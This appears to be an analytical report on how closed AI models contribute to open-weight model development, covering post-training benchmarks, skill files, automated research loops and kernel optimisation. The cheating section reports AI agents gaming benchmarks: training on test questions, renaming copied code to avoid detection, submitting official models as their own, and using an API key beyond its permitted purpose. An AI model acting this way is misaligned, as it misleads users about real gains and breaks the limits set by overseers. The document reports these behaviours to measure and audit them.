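The harness also affected the score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex program but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The untrained models scored about as low.

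### Why agents can win on a narrow target

In one case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of function calling (also known as tool calling), compared with 67% for Google's official version. In the test, the model receives a request and a description of a function, and must write a correct call with exactly the right values.

This task is close to ideal for an agent. The answers are short and follow a fixed format, so SFT can teach them from examples, and many examples are publicly available. A program can grade the answers immediately, so the agent quickly learns whether a change helped. The base models also had a lot to gain from learning the format alone. Even with examples in the prompt, three of the four scored 0%, which suggests that they weren't producing calls the test could parse.

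Google's official model has to hold conversations, write, program, work in many languages and behave safely, and training that improves one of these can make another worse. The agent was scored only on function calling, so it could give up all of these without lowering its score.

The creative writing test has no such shortcut. A language model judges each story against one written by Qwen3-1.7B, and no single answer is correct. The best agent scored 10.2%, compared with 70.2% for the official models.

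The 89% is a selected result. The same agent averaged 30.8% on function calling across all four base models and the repeated runs, partly because several of its runs broke the rules. An agent also beat the official version of SmolLM3-3B, which Hugging Face had trained specifically to use tools, by 91% to 84%. Rank and colleagues count a third win, on GPQA, where an agent's Gemma-3-4B scored 33% and Google's scored 31%. With 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

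### Cheating by training agents

Another agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex, checks the code from every run for forbidden data and models. Any run it flags receives the untrained base model's score. This removes any gain from cheating but adds no further penalty, so an agent whose honest attempts have failed loses nothing by breaking the rules.

Rank and colleagues audited the agents they had added most recently and found 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. The most common method was to load the test questions and train on them. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the whole GPQA test ten times in its training data, and its script included a comment that the purpose was to overfit. Other agents copied test questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples.

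Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval. If each flag was for a separate run, two-thirds of its HumanEval runs received the base score, which helps explain its weak result there. In one case it had copied functions and changed only their names, by adding "_custom". Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents may be better at finding ways to cheat. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results weaken that conclusion, since it came second and had no flags.

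Some violations may have been mistakes. The function-calling test is on Hugging Face under the heading "train", although it contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used it as training data for three of the four base models. Since a flagged run gets the base model's score, its 89% run must have passed the check, but the check can miss violations.

Cheating is also sometimes hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering. The rules allow an agent to read the test questions and run the test any number of times. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions the model it was training had failed, then wrote training examples for those kinds of failure. The researchers count this as contamination, but an engineer improving a product would call it error analysis. Even an agent that never does this can keep whichever version happens to do best on the questions it has seen.

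Agents also submitted finished models they had not trained and used services without permission. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B after its own training attempts had produced garbage. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI API key that it was allowed to use only for grading. About two and a half hours into one run, it wrote that it must not use the key to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts, it used the key for that purpose anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the model.

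If a training run failed for somebody training a model at home, the agent could sensibly submit the official version instead, provided it said so. Training on the test would do more harm, because the user would think the model had improved when it hadn't. A misused key could cost money, so an agent left to work overnight should have only the keys it is allowed to use.

### Results since March 2026

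A later version of *PostTrainBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent and still 51.1% for the official models. Claude Opus 4.7 took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard on April 24, and the researchers added GPT-5.5 five days later.

The rise from 23.2% to 27.9% isn't a clean measure of progress, because the benchmark and its audits have changed between versions. In early March, for example, the researchers repeated runs of five agents after finding that some agents had edited the template that formats the prompts. Some newer entries were also "reprompted", meaning that a person told the agent to continue whenever it stopped before the ten hours were up.

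*TrainExplorer* (2026) compares newer agents on the same seven tests and reports each base model separately. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| GPQA | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
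| ArenaHard | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Overall | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol comes within about 8 points of the official model. That looks far better than the March results, but Qwen3-4B is an easy model to improve. Rank and colleagues got 31.7% from it with examples in the prompt and no training, compared with 8.9% from Gemma-3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol beats the official model on function calling but scores little more than a quarter as high in creative writing, where Claude Opus 4.8 does much better.

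A more structured process seems to help agents here, as it did when Claude designed compression recipes. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved PostTrainBench results this way. One, AutoTrainess, gives the agent separate procedures for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. Another, DataMaster, keeps a shared record of the data sources an agent has found and what it learned from each attempt.

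### Skill files for weaker models

Adding instructions to a model's prompt can also improve its answers, without any training. In Hugging Face's *We got Claude to teach open models how to write CUDA kernels!* (2026), a closed model writes instructions for weaker models on how to write kernels for Nvidia's chips and package them for PyTorch.

A person first worked through the task with Claude Opus 4.5, checking its results and adding links to documentation. A tool called upskill then used a Claude model to turn the record of that session into a skill file. The example file, about 520 tokens long, describes how to lay out the project and configure the build. It also includes facts that are tedious to look up, such as the version number that identifies the H100 to the compiler. The user copies the file into another agent's skills folder, and upskill tests that agent with and without the file.

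The results differed by model:

| Model | Effect of the skill file |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (open-weight) | More accurate, with fewer tokens |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | No satisfactory gain; Hugging Face suggests rewriting the file |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | No clear gain in accuracy, with more tokens |

An earlier, simpler skill based on existing documentation made some models worse. Hugging Face's own result for Claude Opus 4.5 contradicts its claim that a skill that works on a weak model will definitely work on a stronger one.

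The post also shows GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good home computer, improving from 40% to 85%. This example comes from a walkthrough of the tool's commands, where some of the results don't match the commands above them. For instance, one command lists Haiku and Kimi, but the results below it are for Haiku and Sonnet. The 45-point gain is therefore better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

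The tests are weak evidence of ability. In one, the model has to write a build file for the H100, and any answer containing "9.0" passes, which is the version number that the skill file supplies. Another checks for the name of a standard file that CUDA programs include. Neither test compiles or runs a kernel, so a model can pass by copying from its instructions. Claude writes both the instructions and the tests. Higher scores on KernelShift, which runs and times the kernels, would be much stronger evidence that a skill file helps.

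A skill file adds little reading time. At the 460 tokens per second that ds4 reaches on long prompts, a laptop reads 520 extra tokens in a little over a second. The file's effect on the length of the answer matters more, because the model writes tokens much more slowly than it reads them. If the instructions save the model from writing 1,000 tokens of failed attempts, the same laptop finishes nearly 40 seconds sooner, but an answer 1,000 tokens longer adds the same amount of time.

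Several research groups have measured skill files with better tests. *OpenSkill* (2026) compared three methods of producing skills, all with Claude Opus 4.6 as the writer. It gave the skills unchanged to four weaker models, including the open-weight Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3. Skills from two of the methods transferred well, but skills from the third made the models perform worse than they did with no skill. Because the same closed model wrote all three sets, the difference came from the method.

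Small models can gain the most. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) used the older closed model GPT-4o to build a library of skills and tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. With this library, the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B completed 98.5% of the tasks, more than GPT-4o's 96.3%. The reported improvement was 80.8%. If that is relative to its earlier score, Qwen3.5-9B had completed about 54% without help. Simulated chores follow a few fixed patterns, so they are easier to write down than most work.

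Skills can also mislead a weaker model, because a strong model may leave out steps it performs without being told. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), a skill written around GPT-5.4 lowered the score of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller closed model, from 48.0% to 39.5% on a test of spreadsheet tasks. *Skill Transfer* then compared the weak model's failed attempts with the strong model's successful ones and added the missing steps to the skill. On the same test, the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 15.5% with no skill, 25.5% with the original skill and 48.5% with the adapted one. Adapted skills also raised GPT-5.4's score, from 67.5% with the original skill to as much as 81.3%.

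Detailed instructions that help a small model can hinder a stronger one, however. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills developed with the small open-weight model Qwen-3.5-4B contained many workarounds, such as keeping Python commands to a single line. These prevented errors in the small model but kept the stronger Gemini-3.5-Flash from writing complete scripts.

It is therefore uncertain whether a skill made with one model will help another. *SkillGen* (2026) tested 120 combinations in which one model used a skill made with another. Scores rose by more than 5 percentage points in 42% of them and fell in 30%. The remaining 28% includes cases where the system had rejected the skill and so changed nothing. Before adopting a skill, it is worth running a few real tasks with and without it.

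### From one test to general use

PostTrainBench scores each trained model only on the test the agent was training it for. The Gemma model that reached 89% on function calling may have become worse at conversation or mathematics, and the benchmark wouldn't show it. Such losses are common in fine-tuning, because all of a model's abilities share the same weights. The function-calling test also covers only simple single calls. An agent on a laptop has to choose among many tools and use them over dozens of steps, which is much harder.

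PostTrainBench's agents must also begin with a base model, while most home users would begin with the official version and try to improve it for their own work. Hugging Face's example uses the official version of Qwen3-0.6B, since the names of untuned Qwen3 models end in "Base". Agents make large gains by teaching a base model to format its answers, but those gains would mostly disappear with the official version, which can already do this. PostTrainBench doesn't measure how much an agent could improve the official version.

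A narrow gain can still help someone with a narrow task, such as sorting support messages or filling in one kind of form. To check whether the training worked, the user needs examples the agent has never seen, preferably kept on another machine, and a few unrelated tasks to reveal any damage. A skill file carries less risk because it leaves the weights unchanged and the user can delete it. LoRA allows something similar if the user keeps the correction in its own file instead of merging it, loads it only for its intended task, and runs the official model for everything else.

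## Help with training new open-weight models

A closed model can also help before an open-weight model exists. The developer of a new model has to write a training program, prepare the data and choose a design, and a coding agent can do part of each job. Everyone who later downloads the model benefits from any improvement made at this stage.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and post-training follows. A coding agent can take on four kinds of work around these two stages:

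| Work | What it involves | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program that feeds data to the model and adjusts its weights, usually on many chips at once | Write parts of it, speed up its kernels, find bugs |
| Data pipelines | Collecting, cleaning and selecting the text | Write the filters and compare different selections |
| Test environments for reinforcement learning | Tasks for the model to attempt, with programs that check the results | Write both the tasks and the checks |
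| Small-scale experiments | Training many small models to compare designs before the expensive run | Propose changes, run them and judge the results |

The last kind has the best public evidence, because anyone with a single GPU can try it. It also matters for cost because, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), model developers spend more on experiments than on the final training run.

### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

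Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a small program called autoresearch that has a coding agent run these experiments. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and scores the model, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and its training code, which the agent may change freely. The third contains a person's instructions for the agent.

The agent edits the training code, trains a model for exactly five minutes, checks the score, and keeps the change if the score improved. This is the same loop that agents use to speed up kernels, except that the score measures how well the new model predicts text it hasn't trained on:

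bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token) ÷ number of bytes in the text, summed over its tokens

Lower scores are better. A plain byte takes 8 bits, so a model that scores 1.0 could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size. Counting per byte also makes it fair to compare models that divide text into tokens differently.

The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour on one GPU. SkyPilot gave Claude Code 16 GPUs for about eight hours. The agent submitted around 910 experiments, about 700 of which gave valid results, and the loss fell 2.87%, from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte. The GPUs cost about $260, and SkyPilot estimates that the calls to Claude cost about $9.

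| Experiments | What the agent worked on | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Batch size, optimizer and other settings | 1.003 → 0.981 |
| 200–420 | The model's shape, mainly its width | 0.981 → 0.977 |
| 420–560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.977 → 0.975 |
| 560–700 | The optimizer, which decides how to adjust the weights | 0.975 → 0.974 |
| 700–910 | Combinations of settings | Under 0.0001 gained per experiment |

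The first 200 experiments together gained more than five times as much as the next 220. SkyPilot describes the wider model as the biggest single improvement, which may be true of individual changes.

SkyPilot hadn't pointed out to the agent that three of the GPUs were H200s and the rest were slower H100s. The agent noticed that the same code scored about 0.005 better on an H200, because the faster chip ran 9% more training steps in five minutes. It then began testing ideas on the H100s and confirming the best ones on the H200s.

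This difference also affects the headline figure. SkyPilot labels the 0.975 score as an H200 result but doesn't say which chip produced the baseline. If the baseline ran on an H100, the faster chip accounts for about a sixth of the total improvement, and perhaps for all of the gain between experiments 420 and 700.

Belio (2026), in *Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI*, describes a similar run in which an agent worked for 24 hours without human help. It ran 198 experiments, kept 29 changes and lowered the loss by 2.3%. This is close to the gain of about 2.2% that SkyPilot's agent had made after its first 200 experiments. The roughly 700 experiments that followed in SkyPilot's run added only about 0.7 percentage points.

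### What agents find

Much of the other evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, classified the 77 records that people and agents set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

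Most of that speedup came from known techniques. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas made it another 3.0 times faster, and new inventions another 1.6 times. An agent can therefore help a lot without inventing anything if it finds the right techniques and makes them work together.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rates all four as shallow to moderate, though it says they look much like recent human contributions. One agent found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without people noticing. METR warns that the contest record leaves out failed attempts and doesn't show how closely people directed the agents.

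Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a fuller account, including the failures. The company ran Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 for two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. Claude reached it in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human result of 2,990.

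The agents needed about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost about $32,000 at SkyPilot's quoted price. People intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Claude often stopped and waited for instructions, although its rules required it to continue. Codex kept working but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

Both agents relied heavily on methods that human contestants had just published. Claude learned of one important method only because Prime Intellect had to restart it and it then looked up the latest submissions. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

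Prime Intellect later tested 18 models without internet access in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The models started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the human record stood at 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and the open-weight Kimi K3 closed 52%. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so the ten-step difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 means little.

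Again, no model found a fundamentally new method. Most came up with similar ideas, but the best models tested them more carefully, repeating borderline experiments with different random starting values and retrying failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea didn't work.

Ordinary search programs, which beat agents at tuning inference engines, do much worse when agents can redesign the model. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, set nine goals for a language model of about 50 million parameters, such as making it smaller or faster while keeping its loss below a fixed limit. Each search could run up to 100 ten-minute experiments. These are some of the results with Claude Opus 5, showing the best of six agent systems for each goal and TPE, a search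 program:

| Goal | Starting model | Best agent system | TPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 13.2 | 26.4 |
| Less training data (millions of tokens) | 399 | 152 | 388 |
| Less memory during training (GiB) | 44.0 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Faster decode (milliseconds) | 465 | 50 | 231 |

TPE could only vary a fixed list of settings, while the agents could rewrite the code. For example, some agents reduced the number of parameters by applying the same layers repeatedly instead of storing separate ones. Each figure comes from a separate search, so no single model has all these gains, and the searches allowed slightly higher loss than the starting model had. But the results matter for people who run models on laptops, because an agent that helps design a model can make it smaller and faster from the start.

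### Whether the gains hold at larger scale

These experiments help an open-weight developer only if their results hold for a much larger model. Karpathy's own run is encouraging. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), his agent tried about 700 changes over two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his program for training small chat models, and about 20 of them lowered the loss. Those changes also worked on a 24-layer version, cutting the time to match the older model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%.

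*AutoData* (2026), a study of agents that select pretraining data, also uses nanochat. Its 12-layer model has 286 million parameters and its 24-layer model has 1.38 billion. If Karpathy's models were similar in size, the changes still worked in a model about five times larger. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, is about 200 times larger than the 24-layer model.

Chen and colleagues gave the agents' discoveries to a new search, which combined and adapted them, and then trained the resulting model for an hour instead of ten minutes. It scored 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the original design. The two models were essentially the same size, so this shows that the ideas still help with longer training, but not that they work in a larger model.

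Agents have also made clear mistakes. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designed image-recognition models, first with 5.8 million parameters and then with 22 million. It carried its old settings over to the larger model and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. Mixup, a technique that blends training images together, made the small model 0.68 percentage points less accurate but the larger one 0.77 points more accurate. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of object instead of 10, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

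Even small differences in training can change which setting is best. In SkyPilot's run, ending with a lower learning rate sometimes gave better results on the H100s but consistently gave worse ones on the H200s, which completed only 9% more training steps. Some of the agent's other choices suited the five-minute training limit. It halved the batch size to fit in more updates and rejected deeper models because they crashed or completed too few steps. A developer who trains for weeks might need to make the opposite choices.

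Small experiments also mislead when the models are poorly tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* finds that small models are unusually hard to tune, so an idea can look good or bad because of the settings used to test it. Finding how performance changes with size may require testing hundreds of configurations of a small model, but developers commonly try only a few. Agents are well suited to running these repetitive tests.

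Checking results on larger models takes a lot of computing time. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) puts one training run of a 486-million-parameter model at about 45 hours on an Nvidia B200, a newer data-centre chip, which is enough time for 540 five-minute experiments. Somebody therefore has to choose a few ideas to test on larger models, and agents don't yet do this well. *MLS-Bench* (2026) let agents divide a computing budget among models of 51 to 345 million parameters. Only GPT-5.4 improved its results, and it used little of the budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of it and did worse.

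Ideas from the speedrun can reach large models. Muon, an optimizer that a contestant invented there, later helped train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large open-weight models. But a person invented Muon, and METR names no discovery by an agent that has reached large models. Prime Intellect says it has no "strong conviction" that speedrun methods scale up. Its researcher Elie Bakouch writes in *the era of (auto) research* (2026) that people in the speedrun community often doubt it too.

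### What open-weight developers say about their tools

Little public evidence shows that open-weight developers use closed models for this work. Prime Intellect's experiments are the clearest first-hand case. Bakouch says the company is training research agents on top of open models, and the company has published logs of Claude and Codex doing optimizer research on its chips. But it doesn't say that any of the results went into a model it released.

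Some developers say instead that their own models helped. The Chinese company MiniMax says M2.7, its open-weight model with 229 billion parameters, was its first to participate deeply in its own development. During that work, M2.7 wrote dozens of skills for reinforcement-learning experiments. MiniMax also had an internal version of the model build a harness for its research teams that supports data pipelines and training environments. The Decoder reports that the agent searches the literature, tracks experiments, finds bugs and fixes code.

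MiniMax says M2.7 takes on 30% to 50% of the workload in certain research and development scenarios, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which scenarios MiniMax chose or how it measured the work. An agent could do half the tasks and save little time if people still do the slow ones. In July, METR (2026) proposed a more informative measure, the amount of money at which people and AI agents make equal progress on the same problem.

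According to handyai's *Model Drop*, DeepSeek similarly says its engineers use its open-weight V4-Pro for coding inside the company. They rate it above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, but below Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. DeepSeek evidently has a basis for comparing the models, but testing a rival's model is normal and doesn't show that anyone used Claude to build V4.

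Outsiders would have trouble telling whether such use is common. A finished model's weights don't show who wrote the training code. Developers may also prefer not to disclose the use, since providers can restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. Disclosures that do exist may lack detail. *AutoData* says in its appendix that its researchers used AI assistants to polish the text and debug experiment code, but doesn't name the assistants.

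### When engineering includes distillation

Large-scale distillation is easier for a provider to detect, as Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese laboratories suggests. Anthropic's published figures are its own counts, and they measure how much the laboratories collected, not how much their models improved.

Engineering work and distillation can also happen in the same project. In *Athanor* (2026), four AI agents post-trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 104 hours. Computing and the agents' model calls cost about $12,000. Their general-purpose model scored 67.3 on the main set of tests, compared with 66.5 for Qwen's official version. On a second set, which the agents didn't know existed, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9. This is a much stronger result than those on PostTrainBench, where agents had ten hours and trained a separate model for each test.

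The agents had no teacher model to supply answers, but much of the public training data they used had been distilled from stronger models by its publishers. Qwen's developer had also used distillation, from its own larger models, to make the official version. The agents' engineering skill and the stronger models' answers both contributed to the result, and the final scores can't show how much came from each.

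The two are even harder to separate when one closed model writes the pipeline and produces the data. Suppose a developer asks an agent to improve an open model's ability to fix bugs. The agent could do that in several ways:

| What the closed model does | What the open model learns from | Type of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a program that plants bugs in public code and runs tests on the repairs | Its own successful attempts | Engineering |
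| Also grades how clear each repair is | Its own attempts, as ranked by the closed model | Mixed: the closed model's judgement shapes the training |
| Writes 500 example repairs while building the pipeline | The closed model's answers | Distillation on a small scale |
| Writes a script that requests 100,000 repairs from the closed service | The closed model's answers | Distillation on a large scale |

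Only the script would produce the high-volume, repetitive requests that Anthropic looks for. The 500 examples would probably look like part of an ordinary coding session. A developer could estimate how much the examples mattered by retraining without them in the same pipeline, but an outsider has neither the data nor the code to do this.

If the agent works unattended, even the developer may not know that a closed model generated some of the training data. On PostTrainBench, for example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training data with an API key it had been given for grading.

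## How much of the gain depends on the closed model

To measure spillover, we have to compare what people achieved with the closed model to what they would have achieved without it. Closed models did most of the engineering described so far, but an open-weight agent might have written the same kernel, and a search script might have found better settings.

### The counterfactual

Let G be the gain in speed, memory use or quality that a group of people makes with a given method. Then

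spillover = G(closed) − max[ G(open), G(search), G(labour) ]

G(closed) is the gain people made with the closed model. The terms in brackets are the gains the same people would have made, with the same time and budget, using the best open-weight model, ordinary automated search, or their own labour. The formula subtracts the largest of these because people without a closed model would presumably use the next best method.

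Here is an invented example. A developer has one weekend and $50 to speed up an engine that produces 20 tokens per second:

| Method (invented figures) | Tokens per second afterwards | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 30 | 1.5 |
| Best open-weight model | 28 | 1.4 |
| Automated search | 25 | 1.25 |
| Own labour | 22 | 1.1 |

The spillover is only 2 of the 10 tokens per second gained, because the open model would have delivered the other 8. The developer could still truthfully announce that a closed model made the engine 1.5 times faster.

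The result also depends on the date. If the best open model a year earlier had reached only 22 tokens per second, search would have been the best alternative and the spillover would have been 5. Spillover is negative when the closed model does worse than an alternative the developer could have tried.

Sometimes people would have reached the same result without the closed model, only later. It then makes more sense to count the hours and money the model saved in reaching it. For example, antirez says his ds4 engine would have taken longer without GPT 5.5.

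### Open and closed agents on the same kernels

KernelShift, the benchmark of processor kernels, comes closest to a fair comparison. Huang and colleagues ran six models in the same harness, an open-source program called nanobot, with the same tools and limits. These are the speeds of the agents' kernels relative to the expert code:

| Model | Weights | ncnn | llama.cpp | SIMD Loops | KleidiAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
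| GLM-5.3 | Open | 2.74 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 2.60 | 1.71 | 1.52 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Closed | 2.16 | 1.33 | 1.54 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 2.05 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Closed | 1.11 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 1.09 | 0.85 | 1.46 | 0.23 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest average in every column. Someone who used Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite llama.cpp's kernels would have got a 1.71-times speedup, but none of it would have counted as spillover, because GLM-5.3 did slightly better. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been the only open option, using Claude instead would have doubled the speed of the finished kernels. The release of one open model can therefore completely change how much of the gain depends on the closed model.

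The harness can matter more than the choice between the top models. On the llama.cpp kernels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.24 in Claude Code, 1.45 in nanobot and 1.92 in a minimal loop that does little more than pass tool calls. That range is much wider than the gap between GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8. Huang and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 only in nanobot, so it might do better or worse in another harness. Opus 4.8's best result against KleidiAI, 0.70, came from Claude Code, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from the model.

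The order changed on SME2, Arm's newer matrix instructions. Huang and colleagues gave five of the models six KleidiAI kernels with the older vector instructions and six with SME2, and ran each set three times:

| Model | Weights | Older instructions | SME2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.56 ± 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.21 ± 0.19 |
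| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.09 ± 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Closed | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.01 |

GLM-5.3 lost more than half of its relative speed, while Opus 4.8 lost none. The gap of 0.35 between them on SME2 is a little over twice its standard error, but with only three runs per model, that is only suggestive. GPT-5.6-luna, a closed model, fell as steeply as the two open ones, so the results don't split simply between closed and open models.

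The size of the hardware change seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues moved eight of Arm's loops to SVE2, a modest extension of the older vector instructions, GLM-5.3 kept 94% of its relative speed and ended at 1.81, close to Opus 4.8's 1.96.

Even the SME2 result isn't spillover for most users. Arm publishes its own SME2 kernels under a permissive licence, and these run at 1.00 on the same scale, so the best alternative to Claude is to download Arm's library. A closed model's advantage here is useful only for an operation or chip that no specialist has written kernels for yet. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are hard to benchmark because there is no expert code to compare with.

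### Server settings and post-training

An open-weight model also did well at tuning an inference server on an H100. In *INFERENCEBENCH*, GLM-5 came second of 15 agent configurations, with an overall speedup of 6.20, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 8.08. GLM-5 finished ahead of every configuration from OpenAI and Google. The difference between the top two is about one standard error, so chance could explain it.

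Nearly all of Sonnet's lead came from the decode scenario, where it averaged 12.03 and GLM-5 averaged 4.45. The two were level on prefill, and GLM-5 had the best score of any agent in the balanced scenario, 3.66. GLM-5's scores varied widely under heavy load, averaging 26.36 with a standard error of 12.70.

GLM-5's rank depends partly on how often other agents failed to leave a valid server. In any case, the best alternative to a closed model here was parameter search, which beat every agent overall. The spillover from Sonnet was therefore negative by the formula.

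For post-training, recent scores for open models come mostly from the people promoting them. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*, a results table from May 2026, lists a developer-reported score of 31.9% for the open-weight GLM-4.7 working within a system called ANDES. GLM-4.7 gets about 20% with a plain scaffold, and the best Claude entry, Opus 4.6 with a longer context, gets 28.5%. On these figures, ANDES added about 12 points, more than the gap between plain GLM-4.7 and Claude.

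The scores in the table may not be comparable, though. The table gives 44.8% for the official models, which is the figure for Qwen3-4B alone in *TrainExplorer*, whereas the average for all four official models is 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.6's ordinary entry, 23.2%, is its average over all four. If the 31.9% for ANDES comes from Qwen3-4B alone, it barely improves on the 31.7% that Rank and colleagues got from that model with a few examples in the prompt and no training. The score is therefore weak evidence that an open agent has overtaken Claude at this work.

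### Open models working on open software

An open-weight model was already doing this kind of engineering in January 2025. In *ggml : x2 speed for WASM by optimizing SIMD*, Xuan-Son Nguyen (ngxson, 2025) proposed a change to llama.cpp that adds vector instructions for WebAssembly, the format in which browsers run compiled programs. The change makes llama.cpp faster in browsers, twice as fast according to its title. Nguyen wrote the tests and the prompts, and credited DeepSeek-R1 with 99% of the code.

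Nguyen used no coding agent, only DeepSeek's free chat page, and R1 took three to five minutes for each reply. According to *convert ARM NEON to WASM SIMD prompt* (ngxson, 2025), R1 converted the kernels for simple number formats from existing Arm code on the first try. For the more complicated formats, it had to write new code, and Nguyen usually prompted it another four to eight times. The hardest kernel didn't work until Nguyen told R1 to optimize one part and leave the rest alone. Nguyen says the model saved a second weekend of work.

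The maintainers merged the change about two weeks later, after people made some repairs. The final version of *ggml : x2 speed for WASM by optimizing SIMD* credits another contributor, camel-cdr, with improving one function and removing a line that wrote past the end of a block of memory. llama.cpp's current rules would forbid the original pull request because an AI wrote nearly all of it.

Nguyen doesn't report trying a closed model, which might have done the same job faster or with fewer prompts. In a short post about the request, Willison (2025) describes giving a small programming task of his own to both R1 and OpenAI's closed o1, and preferring R1's answer. This is one person's judgment of one task, but it suggests that the best open alternative was already respectable in early 2025.

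In 2026, another developer mixed open and closed models to write code for an AMD W7900, an older graphics card with 48 GB of memory that existing software used poorly. Over a few days, the developer ran a loop of about 800 iterations with a variety of leading models to produce code for a Qwen3.6 mixture-of-experts model. The developer reported that prefill ran 20% faster and decode 50% faster than the best llama.cpp results, and that the open-weight Kimi K2.6 did "surprisingly well" in the project.

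One of the loop's fixes sped up the step in which the model chooses experts for each token. A single thread of the graphics chip had been making 2,048 comparisons one after another while the other threads waited. Spreading the comparisons across the threads made that kernel 5.7 times faster and the whole model 6.6% faster. The developer's notes on the fix don't record which model proposed it. Without such records for all 800 iterations, nobody can work out how much the closed models added to what Kimi K2.6 would have done alone.

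The public engine *hipEngine* probably grew out of this work, since its developer tuned it mostly on a W7900 and at first for the same model. Its results show how much a speedup depends on the baseline. In one table for the W7900, llama.cpp decodes at 54 tokens per second and hipEngine at 113, which is 2.1 times as fast. In another, apparently for the same card, llama.cpp reaches 106 and hipEngine 117, which is 10% faster. The tests differ in their prompts and settings, but hipEngine's larger lead in the first table comes mostly from llama.cpp's lower speed there.

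hipEngine's developer also found errors in other people's AI-written code. One fork of llama.cpp, given the same text 16 times, continued it in 16 different ways under conditions where the answer should have stayed the same. A gain that comes with faults like this shouldn't count in full, whichever model wrote the code. The developer has since started having DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, tune its own engine, but gives no results yet.

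### Saved labour

*Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) describes how HeyGen, an AI video company, used Claude Code to speed up the decoder of Wan 2.2, an open video model. The decoder turns the model's internal output into video frames. HeyGen had earlier made the decoder three times faster in 105 experiments steered by hand, and Claude Code reached the same speedup in 18.

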